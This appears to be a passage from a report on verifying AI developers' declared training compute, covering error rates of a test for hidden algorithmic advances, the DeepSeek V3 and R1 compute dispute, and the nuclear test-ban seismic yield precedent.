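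Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a co-founder's explanation that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A treaty inspector should expect a government to raise the same objection, and to have stronger grounds for it.

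Measuring the error rates of the test for hidden advances would require a different simulation. Researchers would invent developers with lasting differences in efficiency, and give each model a true training compute and a slightly inaccurate declaration. Public methods would improve over time. One developer would receive a hidden advance of known size, and a simulated inspector would look for it using only scores and declared compute. Repeating this thousands of times, with scatter taken from real models, would show how often the inspector was wrong. Without such a simulation, simple calculations can estimate the error rates roughly.

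### How often a flag would be right

Suppose inspectors test 1,000 models and 50 of them (5 per cent) conceal an advance. If the test caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 38 per cent of the honest models, it would produce 45 correct flags and 361 false ones, so only about 11 per cent of flags would be correct.

All three rates are assumptions. The 38 per cent comes from a simulation of a different task, and nobody knows how common hidden advances are. The table keeps the catch rate at 90 per cent and varies the other two.

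| False alarm rate | Correct flags if 1% of models hide an advance | If 5% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 14% | 6% | 25% | 62% |
| 2.3% | 28% | 67% | 91% |

A flag is still informative in the original example, since it raises the probability of a hidden advance from 5 to 11 per cent. Passing the test lowers it to about 0.8 per cent. But the bottom row is optimistic, because the simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require a larger residual, which also lets more real advances pass.

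### The smallest advance the test would catch

Assume honest models' scores scatter around their predictions in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 units, and inspectors flag any model that scores more than 0.4 units (two standard deviations) above its prediction. With the average slope k of 0.168 from the Llama families, that threshold corresponds to a compute multiplier of exp(0.4/0.168), or about 11.

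Only 2.3 per cent of models with honestly declared compute would exceed the limit by chance. A model with a hidden advance equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute would exceed it only half the time. The test would usually miss smaller advances, and would catch a threefold one about one time in seven. An advance would need to be equivalent to about a 50-fold increase to have a 90 per cent chance of detection.

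| Scatter among honest models (units) | Advance with a 50% chance of detection | Advance with a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.8 times the compute | 2.7 times |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 350 |

A scatter of 0.2 units is a guess, but not an especially pessimistic one. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found within developers would correspond to about 0.24 units, though it probably overstates the problem. Measurement is also poor for some of the models that inspectors would care about. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans about 0.7 units on the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, more than the frontier gains in a year.

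Reference models have the same problem. On Epoch AI's index, the interval for Meta's Llama 3-70B runs from 94 to 125, a range equal to about two years' progress at the recent rate.

The smallest detectable advance also depends on the slope k. The limit of 0.4 units corresponds to a multiplier of 7.4 with the Llama 2 slope of 0.20, and 28 with the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.12. The false-alarm rate of 2.3 per cent depends on the residuals following a bell curve, but three of four statistical tests on the real benchmark data found a conflict with that assumption. If extreme residuals are more common than a bell curve predicts, more than 2.3 per cent of honest models will exceed the limit.

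With a scatter of 0.2 units, flagging every model more than 0.06 units above its prediction, a multiplier of about 1.4, would catch 90 per cent of advances worth 6.6 times the compute, with a false alarm rate of 38 per cent. An inspector who wants far fewer false alarms would have to miss more advances of this size or find a way to reduce the scatter.

### Testing again, and testing several models

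Running the same test more often increases the number of false alarms. If each honest model has a 2.3 per cent chance of being flagged, a developer who submits ten honest models has about a 21 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. If the false alarm rate is 38 per cent per model, the chance reaches 76 per cent with three models. Inspectors therefore need to set the false alarm rate for a whole year of testing, not just for one model.

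Retesting a single model and averaging the results reduces only the errors that change from one test to the next. Suppose measurement noise accounts for half the variance in the scatter of 0.2 units, and lasting differences between models account for the rest. Endless retesting would reduce the scatter to 0.14 units and the multiplier at the limit from 11 to 5.4. Neither could fall further, because a model that is unusually good at benchmarks would be just as good at them on every retest.

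Averaging the residuals of several models from one developer can lower the limit. If the residuals were independent, averaging four would halve the scatter and lower the limit to 3.3 times the compute. But they are unlikely to be independent, because the models share staff, data and code. If half the variance is common to all of a developer's models, averaging four lowers the limit only to 6.6 times.

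Inspectors can remove that common part by comparing a developer's new models with its old ones. Under the same assumptions, comparing four new models with four old ones would lower the limit back to 3.3. Like METR's comparison of Anthropic with its own past, this would still miss any advantage the developer already had.

The paper that proposes the acceleration test describes its method as ad hoc and suggests borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics for data that arrive over time. One standard method keeps a running total. For each new model, inspectors add its residual, measured in standard deviations, and subtract an allowance of one half. They reset the total to zero if it falls below zero. If it rises above four, they raise a flag.

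If residuals are independent, models from honest developers would cause a false alarm about once in 340 tests. A developer with a hidden advance worth 3.3 times the compute, which raises each residual by one standard deviation, would exceed the limit after about eight models on average. Inspectors who judged each model separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would need about 25 models. Combining the results takes fewer models because a run of moderately high residuals counts as evidence even if none is remarkable alone.

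A large developer could still take years to produce eight models. The running total also accumulates the inspectors' mistakes. If they underestimate public progress by 0.1 units, up-to-date honest developers will set off a false alarm about once in 27 tests instead of once in 340. The inspectors could reduce this risk by subtracting the average residual of all developers tested in the same period, since an error in the allowance for public progress should affect everyone.

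### How the costs should set the threshold

The limit of two standard deviations is only a convention. A better limit would reflect the harm done by each kind of mistake. Let A be the harm from wrongly flagging an honest developer and M the harm from missing a hidden advance. Flagging a model does less expected harm than letting it pass when the probability of a hidden advance is greater than A/(A + M). If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, inspectors should flag a model when that probability is above one in eleven.

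The next table shows the results of applying this rule to 1,000 models, of which 5 per cent have a hidden advance equivalent to ten times the compute. The assumed values are again 0.2 units for the scatter and 0.168 for k.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false accusation | Residual that triggers a flag | False alarm rate | Hidden advances caught | Total flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
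| Equal | 0.50 units | 0.6% | 29% | 21 | 14 |
| 10 times | 0.26 units | 10% | 74% | 129 | 37 |
| 100 times | 0.02 units | 46% | 97% | 482 | 48 |

A test that flags almost half of all honest developers can therefore be reasonable if missing an advance would be disastrous and a flag leads only to a few questions. It would be indefensible if every flag led to sanctions. A private request for training records takes up some of an honest developer's time and reduces its secrecy, while a public accusation against a government could end the cooperation that inspectors need for access.

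This is a good reason to set one limit for asking questions and a much higher one for making an accusation. Inspectors might ask about any residual above 0.26 units but never make a formal accusation based on a score alone. The parties to an agreement would also have to settle both limits before testing began. A government that feared a rival's secret progress would want the bottom row of the table, and one whose companies were under inspection would want the top row, so neither could be trusted to choose after seeing the results.

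## The dispute over DeepSeek's declared training compute

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek, an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a model called V3 and declared so little training compute that many people did not believe the figure. There was no agreement to enforce, but outsiders faced the same problem an inspector would face when using the proposed test. The model performed better than its declared compute seemed to allow, and there were several possible reasons.

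### What DeepSeek declared

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, with the same computing speed but slower links between chips. The report gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, made up of 2.664 million for pre-training (180,000 per trillion tokens), 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

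The dispute grew after 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was built on V3 and roughly matched OpenAI's o1. Some people suspected the company of using far more compute than it had declared.

### How surprising was V3?

Epoch AI traces part of the doubt to a comparison with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much compute as V3 and did much worse on benchmarks. A twofold difference in compute is unremarkable on its own, because Llama 3 70B was eight months older, and if public methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for the same performance would have halved in that time. But V3 also performed clearly better, so its gain in compute efficiency over Llama 3 70B was more than twofold.

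DeepSeek's own tests of base models, meaning models before post-training, allow a comparison with a stronger reference.

| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 72 billion |
| Loss on varied text (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
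| MATH | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 82.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 51.3 | 56.8 | 50.3 |

Llama 3.1 405B had 11 times as many active parameters as V3 and took more than 11 times as many chip-hours to train. V3 nearly equalled Llama's loss and beat it by 10 points or more in programming and mathematics. That suggests V3 used training compute at least 11 times as efficiently as a model only five months older. If ordinary catch-up improves efficiency by a factor of 16 a year, the median in Scher's estimate, five months of it would leave a factor of about 3.5 unexplained. Some of that may reflect inefficiency in Llama 3.1 405B, which many people consider a poor reference for that reason.

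How surprising V3's declared compute was thus depended on which models it was compared with. V3 was unusually efficient next to Meta's models, but not by enough to show that the declaration was false.

### Epoch AI's consistency check

Epoch AI tested the declaration by calculating the compute in two ways. The first applies the usual formula to the 37 billion parameters that are active for each token:

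6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The other calculation starts from the chips' maximum speed. Epoch AI assumed that an H800 can perform up to 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision DeepSeek mostly used. At that speed, 2.664 million chip-hours would allow 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The declared training would have used about 23 per cent of this capacity.

The 23 per cent figure assumes the slower of two versions of the H800. DeepSeek describes chips joined by NVLink and NVSwitch, Nvidia's fast connections, which suggests the faster version. That version's peak is nearer 2 × 10^15 operations per second, which would put utilisation at about 17 per cent. Both figures are plausible but low, and Epoch AI says the real mystery is why the run was so expensive.

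Its answer is that mixture-of-experts models require a lot of communication. In most of its layers, V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 specialised sub-networks, or experts, spread across different chips. Epoch AI estimates that delivering the tokens would involve moving about 10^20 bytes over the whole run. Sending all of it over the slower network between machines would take 11 days. Returning the results, and repeating the exchange in the stage that adjusts the parameters, could bring the total above the run's 54 days. DeepSeek avoided much of this delay by sending each token to at most four machines and by computing and communicating at the same time.

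The check is good at exposing mistakes. Mertens and colleagues listed a training compute figure for V3 that was about 20 times Epoch AI's and four times what the declared chips could have delivered at full speed.

This arithmetic is less useful against a careful liar. Even with perfect efficiency, DeepSeek could not have done more than 4.4 times the declared training on the declared chips, but a company that understated its tokens could understate its chip-hours to match. Outsiders can confirm V3's size because DeepSeek published the weights and a configuration file, from which Epoch AI calculated that the experts hold 653 billion parameters. They cannot tell from either how many tokens the model was trained on. Epoch AI accepted the declared number because it seemed reasonable for a model of this kind. The arithmetic therefore shows that DeepSeek's account is coherent, but not that it is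 true.

### The estimate for R1

DeepSeek had given fewer details about the reinforcement learning that produced R1, so Epoch AI had to estimate its compute. For the first stage, which produced a model called R1-Zero, it assumed:

- 8,000 training steps, from figures in the R1 paper
- 1,024 questions per step and 64 answers to each, from DeepSeek's earlier work
- 4,000 tokens per answer, from a chart in the paper
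- 8 operations per active parameter for each token, of which 4 were for writing the answer and 4 for learning from it

Epoch AI estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under a fifth of the compute used to pre-train V3. It warned that the number of questions and answers was the largest source of uncertainty in this estimate.

That warning was justified. In January 2026, after a peer-reviewed version had appeared in *Nature*, DeepSeek posted an expanded version of its original paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The expanded version reports that training used 32 questions per step, with 16 answers each, over 10,400 steps. That is 512 answers per step, whereas Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. If Epoch AI's other assumptions are kept, its estimate falls to about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the original and 0.2 per cent of pre-training compute. The true figure is probably higher because answers grew longer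 during training, but even an average of 10,000 tokens per answer would give less than 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The revised paper also reports that the stage occupied 512 H800s for about 198 hours. At Epoch AI's assumed peak speed, those chips could have performed at most 5.5 × 10^23 operations in that time, so the original estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 was impossible on the reported hardware. The lower estimate implies that the chips ran at only 1 to 3 per cent of peak speed. Low utilisation is normal when a model generates long answers one token at a time, but Epoch AI had thought that the realistic level was much higher than this.

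A competent outside estimate of the compute used for reinforcement learning was therefore wrong by a factor of up to 100. This hardly affected the total, because the original estimate adds only 19 per cent to V3's pre-training compute, but an error of this size would matter a great deal for a developer that uses half its compute on reinforcement learning. An increase of 19 per cent is also far too small to explain R1's performance. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. An inspector who expected capability to follow declared compute would have had no warning of such a gain.

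### Did DeepSeek use chips it did not declare?

The research firm SemiAnalysis published the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's hardware in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The firm believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and estimated its investment in servers at about $1.6 billion.

If the estimate is right, DeepSeek could have trained V3 with much more compute than it declared. Ten thousand H800s running for the same 54 days at the same utilisation would have performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations, five times the declared figure. But owning more chips is not evidence that DeepSeek used them for this run. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, keeps them in different places, and uses them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. They object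 that the $6 million figure leaves out most of what the model cost, but do not claim that the final run was larger than DeepSeek said.

The estimate is also uncertain. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a newsletter article whose author also develops open models, cites estimates equivalent to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s. The A100 is an older and much slower chip, so even the top of that range represents far less compute than 50,000 Hopper chips.

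DeepSeek had a reason to understate its compute. Interconnects points out that doing more with less is an attractive story for a Chinese company under export controls. The original R1 paper gave no compute figure for the reinforcement learning, and Patel and colleagues thought this was because a figure would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek's public story suggested. The revised paper reports 512 chips, which counts against that explanation, but the number is DeepSeek's own, and peer reviewers do not normally audit a developer's chip logs.

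### Better architecture and better data

Epoch AI attributes V3's lead over Llama 3 70B to algorithmic progress, and DeepSeek's publications describe the methods in detail. Some of these methods do not help explain the residual. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers, which can theoretically double a chip's speed, and wrote its own software for communication between chips. Like FlashAttention, these methods save chip-hours without reducing the number of operations, so they explain how DeepSeek could afford the run but not why V3 performed so well for a model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

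The mixture-of-experts design probably explains much more, because it lets a model with 671 billion parameters train with the compute of one with 37 billion. Estimates of its advantage in earlier experiments ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. A factor near 20 would by itself explain V3's whole lead over Llama 3.1 405B, but a factor of 2 would leave most of it unexplained.

DeepSeek tested two smaller innovations by training models with and without them. One, multi-token prediction, trains a model to predict more than the next token. The other spreads work evenly among the experts without the usual penalty for imbalance. The larger models in these tests had 229 billion parameters, of which about 21 billion were active.

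| Test | Without multi-token prediction | With it | Old balancing method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on varied text | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.652 |
| HumanEval | 44.5 | 53.7 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Both innovations helped with programming and mathematics but slightly lowered the score for broad knowledge, and neither changed the loss much. They look useful but too small to explain an elevenfold advantage.

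A fourth method, multi-head latent attention, compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. It mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. DeepSeek's experiments also showed a gain in quality over common alternatives, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those results. DeepSeek had published the method with its previous model, V2, more than six months before V3, so an inspector who followed the literature would have had time to include it in the reference methods.

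Outsiders know much less about the data. DeepSeek says it increased the proportion of mathematics and programming, added more languages and removed redundant text. The benchmark results fit this description, since V3's lead over Llama 3.1 405B was large in mathematics and programming, while the two models had almost the same loss on varied text. In a controlled experiment that Dwarkesh Podcast published in 2026, better data saved more compute than better model recipes. Better data is therefore a plausible cause, but the size of its effect is unknown because nobody outside DeepSeek can train a model on V3's data.

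### The distillation allegations

Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek seemed to have trained partly on data from OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid. If so, part of V3's capability came from OpenAI's compute, which DeepSeek did not have to declare.

DeepSeek partly confirms this. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company says it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately including synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training.

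Accidental copying of this kind is hard to avoid. Interconnects notes that ChatGPT's answers are now all over the web and difficult to filter out, and that a developer may prefer to leave them in if they improve the model. A model that sounds like ChatGPT could therefore have learned from public pages, which makes the accusation harder to prove. But other developers were collecting text from the same web, so accidental copying can explain V3's advantage over their models only if DeepSeek kept more of this material or made better use of it.

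V3's test scores also leave it unclear whether the model was distilled. It scored lower than GPT-4o on a test of English facts, as one might expect of a distilled model, but higher on a similar test in Chinese. Training on a lot of Chinese text would produce the same pattern.

DeepSeek disclosed the one clear case of distillation in V3. During post-training, V3 learned to reason from an early model in the R1 series. The 5,000 chip-hours declared for post-training seem far too few to include training that teacher, since R1-Zero took about 101,000. This distillation cannot explain the base model's lead over Meta's, because DeepSeek measured that lead before post-training. Ruling out deliberate distillation from OpenAI would require examining the training data or OpenAI's records of who used its service.

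### One training run or a whole research programme

Much of the coverage treated $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3. DeepSeek had written that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The larger numbers that critics quoted did not measure the cost of that run alone.

| Figure | What it measures | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Chip rental for V3's final training | DeepSeek |
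| 2 to 4 times the declared compute | Pre-training experiments for V3 | Interconnects |
| About $500 million a year | Operating the company | Interconnects |
| $1.6 billion | Total investment in servers | Patel and colleagues |
| $944 million | Operating those servers | Patel and colleagues |

All of these figures except DeepSeek's own are rough estimates. They can all be correct at once, because a company might own a billion dollars' worth of chips and use a small share of them for two months on its best-known model. Interconnects uses Tülu 3 to illustrate the role of experiments. In that project, the Interconnects author's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe.

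The final run is the right quantity for the proposed test because the compute figures for the reference models also cover only final runs. An inspector who counted DeepSeek's experiments but not Meta's would multiply V3's compute by three to five and reduce its elevenfold advantage to between 2.2-fold and 3.7-fold, removing most of the residual through an accounting error.

Someone enforcing a research ban would care more about the experiments. In DeepSeek's two comparisons, each larger model took about 7 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and each smaller one about 2 × 10^22. The draft agreement would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors reading the training code could have found the new methods before DeepSeek trained V3. V3 itself would have been illegal because its training compute was more than three times the cap. But Barnett found that many such innovations needed very little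 hardware, so DeepSeek may have needed runs this large only to confirm ideas that had already worked on a smaller scale.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek gave much of the same information about its next generation. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's compute. For the smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, it gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is only three-quarters of V3's compute, yet in DeepSeek's internal tests V4-Flash's base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks.

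V4-Flash would therefore show a multiplier above 1 relative to its predecessor. DeepSeek lists three changes that could explain this: a new attention design, a new way of connecting the model's layers, and Muon, a different procedure for adjusting parameters that the company says learns faster. An inspector could test each change separately. DeepSeek also says it designed its software to produce exactly the same results each time, which would help an inspector repeat part of the training.

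Other features of V4 would make a declaration harder to interpret. DeepSeek tested some of its software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, and an inspector can convert chip-hours into FLOP only if the developer states which chips it used for training. DeepSeek also trains separate expert models for subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distils them into one model. A declaration that counted only the final model's training would omit the compute used to train the experts.

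### If DeepSeek had published less

The gap between V3's performance and its declared compute raised good questions, but no one could answer them from the gap alone. Epoch AI could calculate the compute because DeepSeek had published the model's size and the number of training tokens. It could connect V3's efficiency to particular methods because DeepSeek had described them and released the weights. The argument remains unresolved where DeepSeek disclosed little, as with its training data.

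If the company had instead offered V3 only as an online service, declared 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and said nothing else, an inspector would not have known how many parameters were active and could not have run the consistency check. After allowing for ordinary catch-up, the multiplier relative to Llama 3.1 405B would have been about 3.5. With the scatter assumed in the previous section, a test limited to 2.3 per cent false alarms would catch an advance of that size about one time in six. Even if the test had flagged V3, the cause could have been undeclared chips, better data, distillation or a new architecture.

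The American companies of the time come closer to a real case of concealment. Epoch AI's best guess in January 2025 was that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading US developers in efficiency. If so, those companies already had methods at least as good as V3's and had kept many of them private. They faced no comparable dispute, partly because they rarely declared the training compute needed to judge their models.

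## A precedent: inferring nuclear-test yields from seismic signals

In the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons larger than a treaty allowed. The main evidence came from a formula that estimates the size of an underground explosion from the strength of its seismic waves. American scientists had fitted the formula mostly to tests in Nevada, and it made some Soviet explosions look far too large. As with DeepSeek-V3, the explanation was innocent. The rock under the Soviet test site transmitted seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada did.

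### A limit of 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It prohibits underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, and a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. According to a participant's memoir, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), negotiators finished the text in about three weeks and left a blank for the limit.

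*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a critical account of US policy, gives the history of that number. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His Secretary of State raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations abroad could easily monitor any of these limits, so van der Vink and Paine think the final choice was meant mostly to protect the American weapons programme.

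Both countries said they would observe the treaty from 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to it until 1990. Weapon designers cannot predict yields exactly, so the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which are compressions that travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the height of the largest wave, A, and the time it takes to complete one cycle, T. They then calculate the explosion's magnitude, m:

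m = log₁₀(A/T) + a correction for distance

They average the results from many stations and convert the average into a yield, using a relation fitted to explosions of known size. The US government classified its own constants. Enough American yields were public, however, for Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, to publish a relation for large explosions in Nevada:

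log₁₀ Y = 1.25m − 4.95

Y is the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton test in Nevada should therefore have a magnitude of about 5.7, and ten times the yield should add 0.8 to the magnitude. The relation has the same form as the one between AI capability and training compute, in which ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

### Why Soviet explosions looked too large

The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that absorbs much less, so an explosion of the same yield produces a higher magnitude there. Seismologists call this difference the bias between the two sites and must subtract it from a Soviet magnitude before applying the Nevada formula.

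The United States had seen this effect in one of its own tests. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device called LONGSHOT on an Alaskan island where the rock also transmits P waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, 3.75 times the actual yield.

Evernden and Marsh put the bias at Semipalatinsk at 0.45. Ignoring it multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(1.25 × 0.45), or about 3.7. The table applies their formula with several possible corrections for the bias. It uses a magnitude of 6.2, the highest that Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk reached under the treaty, and the magnitude that a test of exactly 150 kilotons would produce there if the true bias is 0.45.

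| Bias subtracted | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 | Estimated yield of a true 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 630 kilotons | 550 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 355 | 310 |
| 0.35 | 230 | 200 |
| 0.45 | 173 | 150 |

Seismologists could estimate the bias without knowing any Soviet yields. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. When Evernden and Marsh compared P waves with Rayleigh waves for 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times as high. Hot rock also slows P waves, and their travel times implied a bias of 0.45 as well.

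Other estimates were lower. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, reports a difference of about 0.3 to 0.4. A change of 0.1 in the bias changes the estimated yield by a third, so people could honestly disagree about whether a test near the limit had exceeded it.

### The accusations and the objections

When the two countries began observing the limit in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests reported yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be fairly sure it never underestimated a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction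 as 0.2, which would still have left a legal test at the limit looking twice as large as it was.

Critics of the treaty, such as the Heritage Foundation in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), treated Soviet violations as fact. The Reagan administration was slightly more careful, telling Congress in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation of legal obligations". The accusers cited the tests' high magnitudes and the increase in the largest tests at Semipalatinsk from magnitude 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after the limit took effect. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the Soviet Union may simply have moved its larger tests there from the Arctic.

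Across the whole record the study examined, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. About the same number of American tests did too. If a country tests right at the limit, random error will put about half of the estimates above it. The overall pattern was consistent with Soviet compliance.

The scientists' case was strong, but it did not settle whether every test stayed within the limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for several of the largest explosions. They suspected that local rock properties or small errors in the formula had raised the estimate, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Sykes and colleagues put the average of the six largest tests from 1976 to 1986 at about 150 kilotons. Small breaches were hard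 to rule out, but the evidence did not support the much larger ones that the official correction implied.

Some officials also treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt. Seismologists described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of 2, meaning that 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told senators that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and a country that cheated repeatedly would have had to be lucky every time. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency testified that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as his reason for calling violations likely.

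### What reduced the uncertainty

The treaty already included a way to correct the bias. Its original protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, required each country to disclose the yields of two past or future tests from every geologically distinct testing area. Both yields had to be as near the limit as possible and at least a tenth of it. With those figures, seismologists could have fitted the relation to Soviet rock directly.

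But the exchange depended on ratification, and senators were reluctant to ratify partly because they doubted anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately. The countries did not exchange the data until June 1988. The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the other's figures, and a false yield for a calibration test would have distorted every later estimate.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The Americans used CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so scientists can calculate the yield if they know the properties of the surrounding rock.

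This method also had errors. For a test near 150 kilotons, misjudging the distance to the cable by one metre could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. At the joint test in Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly put the yield of the American explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said that Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and van der Vink and Paine point out that even if it was, the CORRTEX readings were within the method's expected error.

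Seismologists could also reduce random error by combining P waves with other kinds of wave. In Nevada, P waves alone gave yields to within a factor of 1.45, while the other two measures gave factors of 1.74 and 2.13. Combining all three reduced the factor to 1.33 because their errors were largely independent. Calibration still mattered because combining measures does not remove bias caused by the site.

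| Method for Soviet tests | Factor of uncertainty | Range for a 150-kiloton estimate |
|---|---|---|
| P waves, site not calibrated | 2 | 75 to 300 kilotons |
| Several kinds of wave, site not calibrated | 1.5 to 1.6 | about 100 to 225, at best |
| Several kinds of wave, calibrated site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |
| CORRTEX, for tests above 50 kilotons | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

The Office of Technology Assessment projected the figure of 1.3 for a calibrated Soviet site before the joint experiment. Some later evidence supports it. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and measurements from a station in Norway were available for four of the more recent ones. All four fell within a factor of 1.3. Four tests are a small sample, however, and because van der Vink had directed the 1988 study, his paper is not an independent check. The US government declined to release the yields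 of six other Soviet tests, including the one in the joint experiment.

The experiment opened the way to a new verification protocol. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the protocol provides for hydrodynamic measurement, which includes CORRTEX, and for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The treaty was finally ratified in December 1990. Earlier that year, the Bush administration had softened the accusation, telling Congress only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

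### Reference runs as calibration explosions

The comparison with AI is original to this report and does not appear in the works on the test ban. In both cases an inspector measures an output and uses a fitted relation to judge what produced it. Yield corresponds to training compute, seismic magnitude to the capability score, and the rock at the test site to the developer's methods and data.

The comparison is closest when a regulator suspects undeclared compute, because the regulator can mistake the effect of a developer's better methods for extra compute, just as the Americans mistook the effect of the rock at Semipalatinsk for larger explosions.

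Seismologists wanted to know the yield, and the effect of the rock was a nuisance. An inspector looking for hidden algorithms has the reverse problem, because he takes the compute as known and wants to learn about the methods. LONGSHOT is the better parallel because its yield was known, and seismologists learned something about the ground beneath it from the surprising magnitude.

Training runs that both sides observe could serve as calibration explosions. Suppose a developer trains two models with approved methods, using 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, while inspectors independently count the operations. If both models score 0.3 units above the line for public models, that lead is normal for this developer. A later model with the same lead needs no explanation, but one that scores 0.6 units above the line has a remaining multiplier of about 6.

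An AI inspector would learn less from two training runs than a seismologist learned from two explosions. Evernden and Marsh found that magnitude rose with yield at the same rate in hard rock in both countries, so calibration mainly had to establish the bias. In AI, both the bias and the slope differ between model families. If each score had a random error of 0.05 units, two runs a factor of ten apart in compute would leave the slope uncertain by nearly a fifth. More runs would help, but runs near the draft agreement's cap are expensive.

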